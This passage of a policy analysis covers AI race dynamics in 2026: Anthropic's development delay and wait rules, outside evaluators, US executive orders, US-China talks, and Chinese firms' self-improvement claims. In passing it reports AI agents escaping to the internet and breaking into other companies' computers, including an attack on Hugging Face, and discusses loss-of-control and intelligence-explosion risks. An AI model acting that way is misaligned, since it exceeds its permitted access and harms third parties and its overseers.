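Amodei considers a six-week pause very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause that long can let competitors gain ground. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and one of its executives had reported in September seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

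The six-week delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's recent speed. At the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimated, the company makes about 47 extra weeks of progress in a year. It would lose about 11 of those weeks if all its progress stopped for six weeks, and the actual delay affects only one stage of one model. Amodei thinks that extra time would greatly reduce the risk, but the lower end of his range is a year, about nine times as long as the delay.

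Anthropic is also trying out a rule aimed at the self-improvement loop. For 14 days after training, a model that advances the frontier may not help develop later models, although it may do safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect of a wait depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The table assumes that each generation of AI needs the help of the one before it.

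| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Generations a year if training takes three months | Generations a year if training takes one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 52 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 17 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 2 | 3.8 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait changes little. If each generation took only a week to develop, the same wait would cut the number of generations in a given period by two thirds, and a 90-day wait would cut it by more than nine tenths. A fixed wait also prevents generation times from shrinking towards zero, which is Ord's condition for runaway growth. It would do less to slow improvements that don't require a new model, such as better tools for existing agents. A company that waits alone also loses that time to any rival that doesn't wait.

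### Who gains from a slower pace

Some critics see the calls for restraint as a way for the leading companies to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's company, Anthropic, should not set the pace because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar point about the timing of Anthropic's June warning about self-improvement, which came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, predicts that companies with many lawyers will write the rules and then shut others out. He adds that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

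Amodei partly concedes the commercial point. He writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Anthropic's defence, he writes that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that careful practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

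A better defence is that a general slowdown would take away the leader's chance at a much larger advantage. If every company slows down equally, a leader four months ahead stays four months ahead and keeps its position in the market. In the worked example, that lead grows from a 1.8-fold advantage in software efficiency to a 27-fold one if the explosion runs. The larger gap is what would justify triggering an explosion for strategic advantage, so a company that wanted it would have little reason to ask for a general slowdown.

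The critics' charge therefore fits a company that wants to keep its customers and reassure investors, which may partly describe Anthropic. It explains the appeals for common rules better than it explains the six-week delay, which Anthropic took on without waiting for its rivals. Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law that bans superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

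### Promises kept by December

Anthropic has largely kept its promise about evaluators. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

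These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. Zvi concludes that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, though he thinks giving evaluators any access does good. METR's separate study of the pace of research at Anthropic shows why the terms matter. It found that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", ETV Bharat reports, but Anthropic's redactions make this finding hard for outsiders to check.

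In early September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it would slow or stop development of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. Two weeks later, its research model reached the internet. OpenAI stopped development, as it had promised, but decided alone when to restart.

The companies have not yet agreed on a common limit on the pace of progress. Amodei's second step was still a proposal at the end of November, when he asked Congress to make it law.

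### How much delay a company will accept

The events of 2026 contradict the strict form of Vinge's argument. OpenAI halted work on its best models without an agreement or a legal order, while its rivals kept releasing theirs. Anthropic had written in February that it would not pause without a significant lead, but in November it delayed its next model although its American rivals were close behind. Executives who call a pause impossible have therefore already carried out partial pauses themselves.

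But most of these halts are poor evidence of restraint in a race. Even a company with no fear of an intelligence explosion would want to stop and fix agents that break into other firms' computers, because they could anger customers, prompt lawsuits or damage its own systems. OpenAI resumed work once it had made its repairs, and it still plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

The halts were also short compared with the gaps between companies. A company with a two-month lead would lose at most about a quarter of it by halting for 11 days or two weeks, and less if other work continued. No company has yet accepted a delay long enough to put it clearly behind. The events of 2026 are therefore compatible with a weaker version of Vinge's argument, in which competition allows companies to pause to fix problems, but not for long enough to fall behind their rivals.

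Anthropic's delay comes closest to testing that version, because no incident forced it and it lasts six weeks, most of the two-month gap. January will be more informative than November was. If the safety work is unfinished by then and Google is still releasing models, Anthropic will have to choose between meeting its own standard and keeping its position, with no security breach to make the choice easier.

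## What the United States government has done since 2025

Unlike any single company, a government can make every developer in the country slow down, or push them all to go faster. The Trump administration is permitting an intelligence explosion rather than pursuing one. It has declared a race with China, declined to impose binding limits on AI companies and offered them help with security, but none of its main orders sets out to start an intelligence explosion. OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening the self-improvement loop anyway, and the President has refused to restrain them.

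| Text or body | Aim | Money | Power over AI companies | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Win the AI race with China | Recommendations only | None | Not among its listed priorities |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Speed up science with AI | No defined budget | Partnerships | Automates research in science generally |
| Order on frontier models, 2 June 2026 | Defend computers against AI-assisted attacks | Existing grants | Voluntary testing | No mention |
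| Memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | A lasting military and intelligence advantage | Whatever Congress provides | Through contracts | No mention |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Have companies police themselves | None reported | None that anyone can enforce | No reported limit |
| Order on the term "Super Intelligence", 29 September 2026 | Rename AI | None | None | No mention |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October 2026 | Coordinate agencies to keep the American lead | None announced | None announced | No announced role |

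### A Manhattan Project without a budget

The Action Plan's full title begins "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its purpose as achieving and keeping American supremacy over China in AI. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's online collection of AI policies, lists the plan's priorities, including AI research, better tests of models, chip manufacturing and support for open-source AI. Supporting open-source AI fits poorly with a bid for sole dominance, because Chinese developers can download open models too. It makes more sense if the United States wants the rest of the world to build on its technology.

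Four months later, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). Tech Policy Press reported that the order also provides for AI agents that "automate research workflows", which is closer to automated research than anything in the table's other texts. The agents could in principle work on AI research as well as other sciences. But the mission trains its models on federal scientific data, such as NASA's, which is probably more useful for physics or medicine than for designing the next language model.

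The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, or about 7% growth a year. By comparison, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold in a year and a half in the worked example with r = 1.5. Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget and came after deep cuts to federal research grants. The lack of a defined budget suggests that the president did not mean the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally.

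### Thirty days of voluntary access

The June 2026 order deals with dangerous models more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. At about the same time, David Sacks, who had signed the Action Plan as Trump's AI adviser, argued that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

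Under the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text states that nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

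The scheme has two gaps that mean it might not cover an intelligence explosion. The access period is counted back from a planned release, so it never starts for a model that a company keeps for its own research. This is already a practical problem, since METR traced the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models. The test also measures hacking ability, not the ability to do AI research. This second gap may matter less, because a model good enough to take over AI research would probably also be a very good hacker.

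The public can't judge how well the scheme works because the detailed framework is confidential. In September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it.

### What the armed forces and spies want

Trump's strongest language about an AI lead is in a memorandum to the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which sounds very like Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage".

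Several of its instructions also resemble what Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024. Officials had 90 days to draw up plans for high-security computing facilities that could run the next generation of AI systems, and 120 days to set up partnerships with companies that want help against theft and distillation. The help can include vetting staff and protecting data centres. Intelligence agencies must prioritise collecting information on foreign AI, and the government is to create a reserve of outside AI experts.

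But under this plan, agencies are to buy or adapt commercial and open-source models from many suppliers, and to build their own only where commercial ones are inadequate. The memorandum also orders faster purchasing to close a "capability gap" between the models available to national security staff and the more capable ones available to the public. If the government were running a secret crash programme, it would have more capable models than the public.

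The advantage Trump promised would come from using AI faster and more widely than an adversary does. This is closer to the route that Bauschard and The Cipher Brief emphasise, gaining power through adoption, than to Aschenbrenner's. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, and prioritises research on how to achieve this. The requirement covers the systems that agencies use, but not those that companies use to build successor systems.

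### An accord, a name and a task force

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump hosted technology executives at the White House on 29 September and announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would in effect police themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

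An accord of this kind could still be useful, because companies in a stag hunt need to know that the others are holding back, and an auditor with access to all of them could eventually tell them whether that is so. But the reported terms do not limit how much research a company may hand to AI, or how fast.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* traces the change to his United Nations speech a week earlier, where he complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Public opinion may have been another reason. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

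The order defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that existing law calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns that this could be confused with the established scientific meaning. An American promise to lead the world in "Super Intelligence" is therefore not evidence of a plan to build superintelligence. But if the government did adopt that goal, its public documents might read much as they do now. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence could also use the confusion to present it as a ban on AI.

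On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal policy. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. With those members, the Force could run a crash programme or negotiate a slowdown, but its announced work is more modest. It is meant to keep America in the lead, consult groups that range from AI companies to religious organisations, and draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*).

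The Force does not appear to have published a report by the end of November. Its most visible offshoot is a task force at the Justice Department. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, concentrate on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It was not set up to pursue companies that automate their own research on their own chips.

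### Which parts of a crash programme exist

The government has not merged the laboratories, directed their research or taken a formal role in their decisions, and it has ruled out compulsory licences under the June order. The Commission's Manhattan-style proposal of 2024 would also have left the companies independent, but it called for government funding for a dedicated race to AGI, and the government has not budgeted for one.

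The United States has pooled very little of its compute. The planned secure facilities and the Genesis platform would give the government some capacity of its own, but the chips that matter for an intelligence explosion are still divided among rival companies. The country therefore can't use its lead in compute for safety the way a national programme could.

The government keeps some of its AI work secret, including the cyber tests, the framework for voluntary access and an annex to the June memorandum. Most of what it is known to keep secret is its knowledge of other people's models. The annex could in principle contain a secret programme to trigger an intelligence explosion. But a serious attempt would be hard to hide, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips and many of the few thousand people who know how to train leading models. Most of those people work for companies that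 would notice their absence.

Superintelligence is a stated goal in name only. The administration aims to lead, but the texts don't define what winning would mean. Without that definition, officials have no reason to rush towards one particular breakthrough, but also no point at which they could stop.

The federal government's actions are a poor match for the programme Aschenbrenner wanted, but they have made such a programme easier to start. A president who decided to launch one in 2027 could draw on a task force with the right members, plans for secure computing, a list of outside experts and established channels to the companies.

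### What the President has said about brakes

Trump's public statements are more consistent than the orders. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States leads China by at least a year or a year and a half, and that some people say two years. He also said he didn't want to open up American technology, because whoever is ahead has no reason to.

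Trump's estimate of the American lead is about twice ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. It is closer to the gap ChinaTalk would expect if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. If Trump were right, the United States would have more time for the kind of pause that Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead to allow. But Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down, as the fictional President in AI 2027 does.

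At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that in the same speech he called AI almost completely good but said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully.

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, soon after Amodei had proposed one, so his policy is deliberate. It is less clear whether he understood what he was choosing. In his reported remarks, he talks about the lead, the name and the bad elements in general terms, but he doesn't mention AI that builds its own successors, one of Amodei's main reasons for slowing down.

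### Talking to China while racing it

At the same September summit, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct channel for incidents involving AI, according to a White House announcement reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would have to tell the other.

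American and Chinese negotiators had already discussed AI during trade talks just before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The White House then promised a "next" meeting by November, which suggests it counts those talks as the first. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the dialogue to bring fewer misunderstandings, shared methods for testing advanced models, human judgement in control, and quick warnings of serious incidents. It is unclear whether the delegations held a separate formal session in Shenzhen.

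According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

The agreement covers how the two countries use AI in war. It would not stop either of them from letting AI run its own development, though it might slightly reduce the chance that an intelligence explosion ends in a war started by machines. The incident channel is more directly relevant, because if a company in one country lost control of its systems, a prompt warning could keep the other government from mistaking the results for an attack. Bessent's plan to share testing methods would help both sides recognise the same dangers,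 which matters because, in the race models, a rival's optimism can raise the risk for everyone.

The dialogue is consistent with Trump's opposition to global rules, since two governments can warn each other and compare tests without accepting any limits. But Trump has announced that the United States won't hold back, and Chinese officials who believe him have little reason to offer restraint through the dialogue.

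### Who told Washington there was a race

The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026, Wang was at Meta and warning that the industry's path to superintelligence was not inevitable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with the advertisement and draws on a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim (2026) of how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China.

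They date American fears to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military suppliers also warned of Chinese competition when they asked for more spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI and the software company Palantir, which had both pushed for an increase, won large contracts.

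Some Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. They responded with controls on chip exports to China. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race and used it to justify deregulation.

Biden, like Trump, believed the United States was in an AI race with China, yet his 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office and later replaced it with a voluntary scheme. A government can therefore believe in the race and still regulate its companies. Leaving them alone was a separate decision by the Trump administration, and it suited the companies that had promoted the race.

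The study shows who gained from the story more convincingly than it shows that the story changed policy. Pentagon spending on AI might have grown after ChatGPT's release regardless of what Palantir said. The people who tell this history also have interests. Hashim edits Transformer, and the article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

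### The case for clearing the way

Defenders of the administration can accept nearly all of this history and still argue that the competition is real. A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Chinese developers are only months behind the leading American ones, and in NSPM-11 Trump accuses rivals of deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. On this view, American firms lead because the government lets them compete, and its main task is to remove whatever slows them down. Sacks said these obstacles came chiefly from state legislatures and Washington politicians.

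Ordinary companies selling ordinary products look less like a bid for dominance than a crash programme does, so they give China less reason to race or attack. This approach also keeps power divided among several firms.

It works less well as an answer to an intelligence explosion. China's strength in open models, manufacturing or drones makes it a serious competitor, but doesn't show that it is about to automate AI research. The United States also has a large advantage in compute, so it could accept some limits without falling behind soon. Some of the pressure for rules comes from inside the companies, from Amodei and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". If the government treats such rules as obstacles and removes them, it leaves each company to compete under conditions that many of its own staff consider too dangerous.

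The defenders could answer that the leading companies ask for rules that protect their position, as Karpf also suspects. That is a good reason for the government to write the rules itself, using its own information about what the companies are doing. Under a voluntary scheme tied to releases, the government gets that information only when the companies choose to provide it.

### After the midterm elections

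Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Soon after the vote they had at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, with some races undecided, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The new members take office in January.

Novak and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) both predict that the new majorities will investigate the technology companies' dealings with Trump. The journalists are openly hostile to him, and neither mentions plans for an inquiry into self-improving AI. But committees with the power to demand documents could obtain the internal evidence of intent that outsiders now lack.

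Passing a law will be harder. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if Democrats won every undecided race in Novak's count, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives. A compulsory limit on the pace of AI research therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

The new Congress can more easily block a crash programme, because it controls the money for the facilities in Trump's June memorandum and for anything larger. So from January, neither party can easily start a national race or impose a national slowdown without the other. Unless they agree, companies will continue to decide the pace of automated research.

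## Whether China is racing

The case for an American bid depends on what China would do if the United States held back. Katzke and Futerman thought that even a one-in-nine chance of Chinese restraint would justify holding back. People who want to race usually answer that China is already racing. China does compete hard in AI, but a government can want the most useful AI in the world without wanting an intelligence explosion, and Chinese companies may have aims that their government does not share.

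### What the state wants AI for

China's official plans are mainly about using AI. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026) reports that the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a wider "AI+" programme, which spreads AI through industry and government, and that Beijing wants AI integrated across society by 2035. 杨 explains the reasoning in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* that treats AI as a new tool of production and rejects the idea of building a separate mind. 杨 argues that competition is moving from the size of models to their practical use, and that China has millions of factories where models can be tested and improved.

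These aims are very different from building Good's ultraintelligent machine, but the same means could serve either purpose. The same essay praises the "new whole-nation system", under which the state concentrates money and talent on a few key technologies, and mentions "extraordinary measures" for major national projects. A government that works this way could start a crash programme faster than the US government, which needs Congress to approve the money.

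China doesn't seem to be concentrating its chips so far. On 25 November the Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, complained that local governments had rushed to build data centres and filled them with chips too weak for large models, while the best chips were scarce. *算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026), a summary by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, reports that the newspaper called for the market to play the decisive role in allocating resources. A government preparing to pool its chips for one project would be unlikely to let a leading Party newspaper recommend that.

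President Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, saying it should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, explains that speed comes from home-grown innovation, strong industry and varied applications, and does not mention reaching superintelligence first.

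Other official statements sound more competitive. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of global technological competition. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Xi has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally. These statements show that Beijing wants to catch up, but a country can catch up in AI without handing its AI research over to AI systems.

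### Warnings from Beijing

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since September 2024, when they warned in a safety framework that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and seek power. In the 2025 version, this sequence begins with a sudden leap in intelligence, which comes close to describing an intelligence explosion. A later expert commentary on the internet regulator's website referred to risks to human survival, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

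The third version, published in September 2026, warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend". Mint's *AI race* reports that it called for vigilance over whether this trend could exceed human control. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, had already published 彭 and 曾 (2026) in January. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* discussed why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

Chen's priorities in his September essay were different. He lists six threats, starting with hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and undermine the Party, followed by cyberattacks, spying, foreign technology controls, weak regulation and changes in warfare. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告*, thinks Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather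 than a shared task. But Chen runs the security ministry, so one would expect him to list foreign threats.

Xi has asked for cooperation more openly. In July he said that AI should always remain under human control, and in Shenzhen on 19 November he told Trump that their countries should coordinate to keep it that way, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump opposed global rules at the same summit. Xi's offer has conditions, however. In the July speech he also objected to countries that stretch national security in AI and put their own safety above that of others, a criticism aimed at American chip controls.

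A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who has written about Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

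Specialists disagree about how significant the article is. Some Chinese readers take its phrase 智能爆发 loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence that need not involve AI improving itself. The article may also express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Its timing suggests that Beijing may have wanted Washington to read it before the summit. The article does not call for a slowdown, so it does not commit the government or any company to limiting automated research.

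The discussion of existential risk in the Party's theory journal still matters, because it makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders haven't heard of the danger. Two months earlier, in September, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that existential risk was not really an important topic in Chinese policymaking.

Knowing about an intelligence explosion need not make a government cautious, though. A leader who believes AI could escape human control must also believe it could become extremely powerful, and might decide that China has to have it first. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, written for *Qiushi*'s website after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 钟 (2026) calls loss of control a real risk and blames the American preference for markets over safety. 钟 still says that China must on no account refuse to develop AI, and should speed up AI governance while development continues.

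### What Chinese companies have shown

Some Chinese companies talk about self-improvement as openly as American ones do. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told an audience of officials and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. She said there was already "an implementable and actionable path" to it, as Chow reports.

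In September Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) demonstrated how their systems can improve themselves. Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura* mentions the demonstrations but does not say what the systems improved, by how much, or how much people guided them. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model, which it has not yet released, to be "fully self-training". If the company means that the model will choose its own data, run its own training and judge the result, that would go well beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic has reported.

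MiniMax gave more detail when it introduced its M2.7 model in March. It said that M2.7 had spent more than 100 rounds studying failed attempts at programming tasks, rewriting the software that surrounds the model and keeping the changes that helped, which raised performance on MiniMax's internal tests by 30%. The model was improving its tools rather than training a better successor, and people had chosen the tests. The improvement resembles the gains that American companies also report from better agent software, and outsiders can't easily check it.

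Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The remark shows that the company has thought about it, but not that it has built a self-improving system.

Alibaba has the clearest plan. At its cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He treated AGI as a step toward superintelligence and, unlike Trump, used the word "superintelligence" in its strong sense.

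A year later, just before the Washington summit, Alibaba said it was developing a model with up to ten trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It also presented new AI chips and announced plans for data centres with a total capacity of 20 gigawatts, a fifth of the power Aschenbrenner imagined for the largest single cluster. Prensa Libre cites an estimate that the data centres could bring in $160 billion from cloud services. Alibaba therefore has a commercial reason to build them, although the same chips could run automated researchers.

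| Company | Stated aim or claim | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | AI that improves itself as the last stage before superintelligence | Plans for chips, data centres and a very large model |
| MiniMax | A model that helps with its own development | A 30% gain on internal tests from better software around the model |
| Xiaomi | A practical path to "self-evolution" | A demonstration, with few details in press reports |
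| Zhipu (Z.AI) | A "fully self-training" next model | A demonstration, with few details in press reports |
| Tencent | Calls self-improvement a plain idea | Only the remark |

By the standard applied to American companies, Alibaba and Zhipu have at least made research automation a goal. None of the five companies has published anything like Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads, and no outside group has measured their pace as METR measured Anthropic's. They may have automated little, or nobody may have pressed them to disclose how much they have automated. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That impression fits most of the companies in the table better than it fits Alibaba.

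Chinese AI developers also depend on customers adopting their models. Moonshot is forming a team of engineers to help customers install its models, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain has hired MiniMax to build a national platform. The developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, which wins them users abroad and lets them build on one another's work. A company trying to gain a secret and decisive lead would keep such models to itself.

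### Chips and money

Chinese developers themselves say they are behind. The *Hongqi Wengao* essay admits that China still depends on foreigners for high-end training chips, that foreign companies control the main software frameworks, and that Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at finding new ones. It recommends looking for a more efficient route instead of following the Western habit of adding more and more chips and electricity.

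Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China may understate China's difficulty. If many of China's chips sit in local data centres and can't handle large models, as the *Study Times* article says, a crash programme could not simply combine them all. Electricity is less of a constraint, because China has the world's largest power industry and, for now, more power than its good chips can use.

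The gap in spending is also wide. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Later that year, Altman's plans for OpenAI alone came to $1.4 trillion, though over a longer period. Building Alibaba's 20 gigawatts would cost far more than the company promised in 2025, so it has either found much more money or set a target for the distant future.

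The United States has not consistently kept chips from China. In December 2025 Trump said he would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese customers. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* defends the decision by arguing that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being near, and that AI progress had levelled off. The first claim is sound, since there is less point in losing sales to slow a rival if no decisive breakthrough is coming. The second now looks weak, given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace.

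### What a country that is behind would want

A laggard might start an intelligence explosion because it can't win any other way. A laggard that hands its research to AI could overtake a leader that hesitates. A government that expects to lose otherwise has less to lose from a gamble, like the very hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

The worked example shows when this gamble could succeed. Suppose China is six and a half months behind, the middle of ChinaTalk's estimate, and American software is about 2.6 times as efficient as China's. China then hands all its research to AI, with r = 1.5, while the United States does not. China's software efficiency would at first rise sixfold a year if it had as many chips as the United States, and proportionally more slowly if it had fewer.

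| China's research chips | Time to catch up if the Americans stand still | Time to catch up if the Americans continue at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| As many as its rival | 5.5 months | 12 months |
| Four ninths as many (all of China against one of four equal American companies) | 12.5 months | 3.4 years |
| One ninth as many (China against the United States) | 4.2 years | about 15 years |

If the Americans also handed over their research, China would fall further behind in every row. The loss from having fewer chips may be less than proportional, which would shorten the times in the lower rows, but the gamble would still be slow.

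Copying American AI would work better for China than having its own AI improve itself. Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, with far fewer chips, so if American progress stopped, China would catch up by copying in about that time. Self-improvement works better only if China has nearly as many chips as its rival, or once it has caught up and has nothing left to copy. A country in China's position therefore has good reason to let American companies pay for the discoveries and then copy them.

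That changes if the Americans keep their best models secret, because China might conclude that it could stay competitive only by building its own loop. Having more chips would make building one more tempting. So American secrecy and Alibaba's 20 gigawatts matter more for a future Chinese attempt than anything Zhipu has demonstrated.

The same weakness could make China prefer a slower pace for everyone. A general slowdown would hold the software gap at about 2.6-fold instead of letting it grow to 76-fold, and would give Chinese chipmakers time to replace Nvidia. This self-interest makes Beijing's appeals for cooperation easier to believe.

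But China has little reason to accept Amodei's version of a slowdown, which includes tighter chip controls. The nationalist newspaper *Global Times* said his essay had a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI. Selina Xu, who directs research on China and AI policy in the office of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reports that Chinese policymakers already think export controls are slowing China down. From their point of view, the United States is now asking China to slow down further voluntarily.

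Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans describe, according to Mint. He said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he acknowledged a need for balance. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab makes a similar but less alarming point, that people in American laboratories may simply see more dangerous things. If Chinese developers won't believe in the danger until they have caught up, they will be willing to slow down only when the race is at its closest.

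### The case that China is not racing

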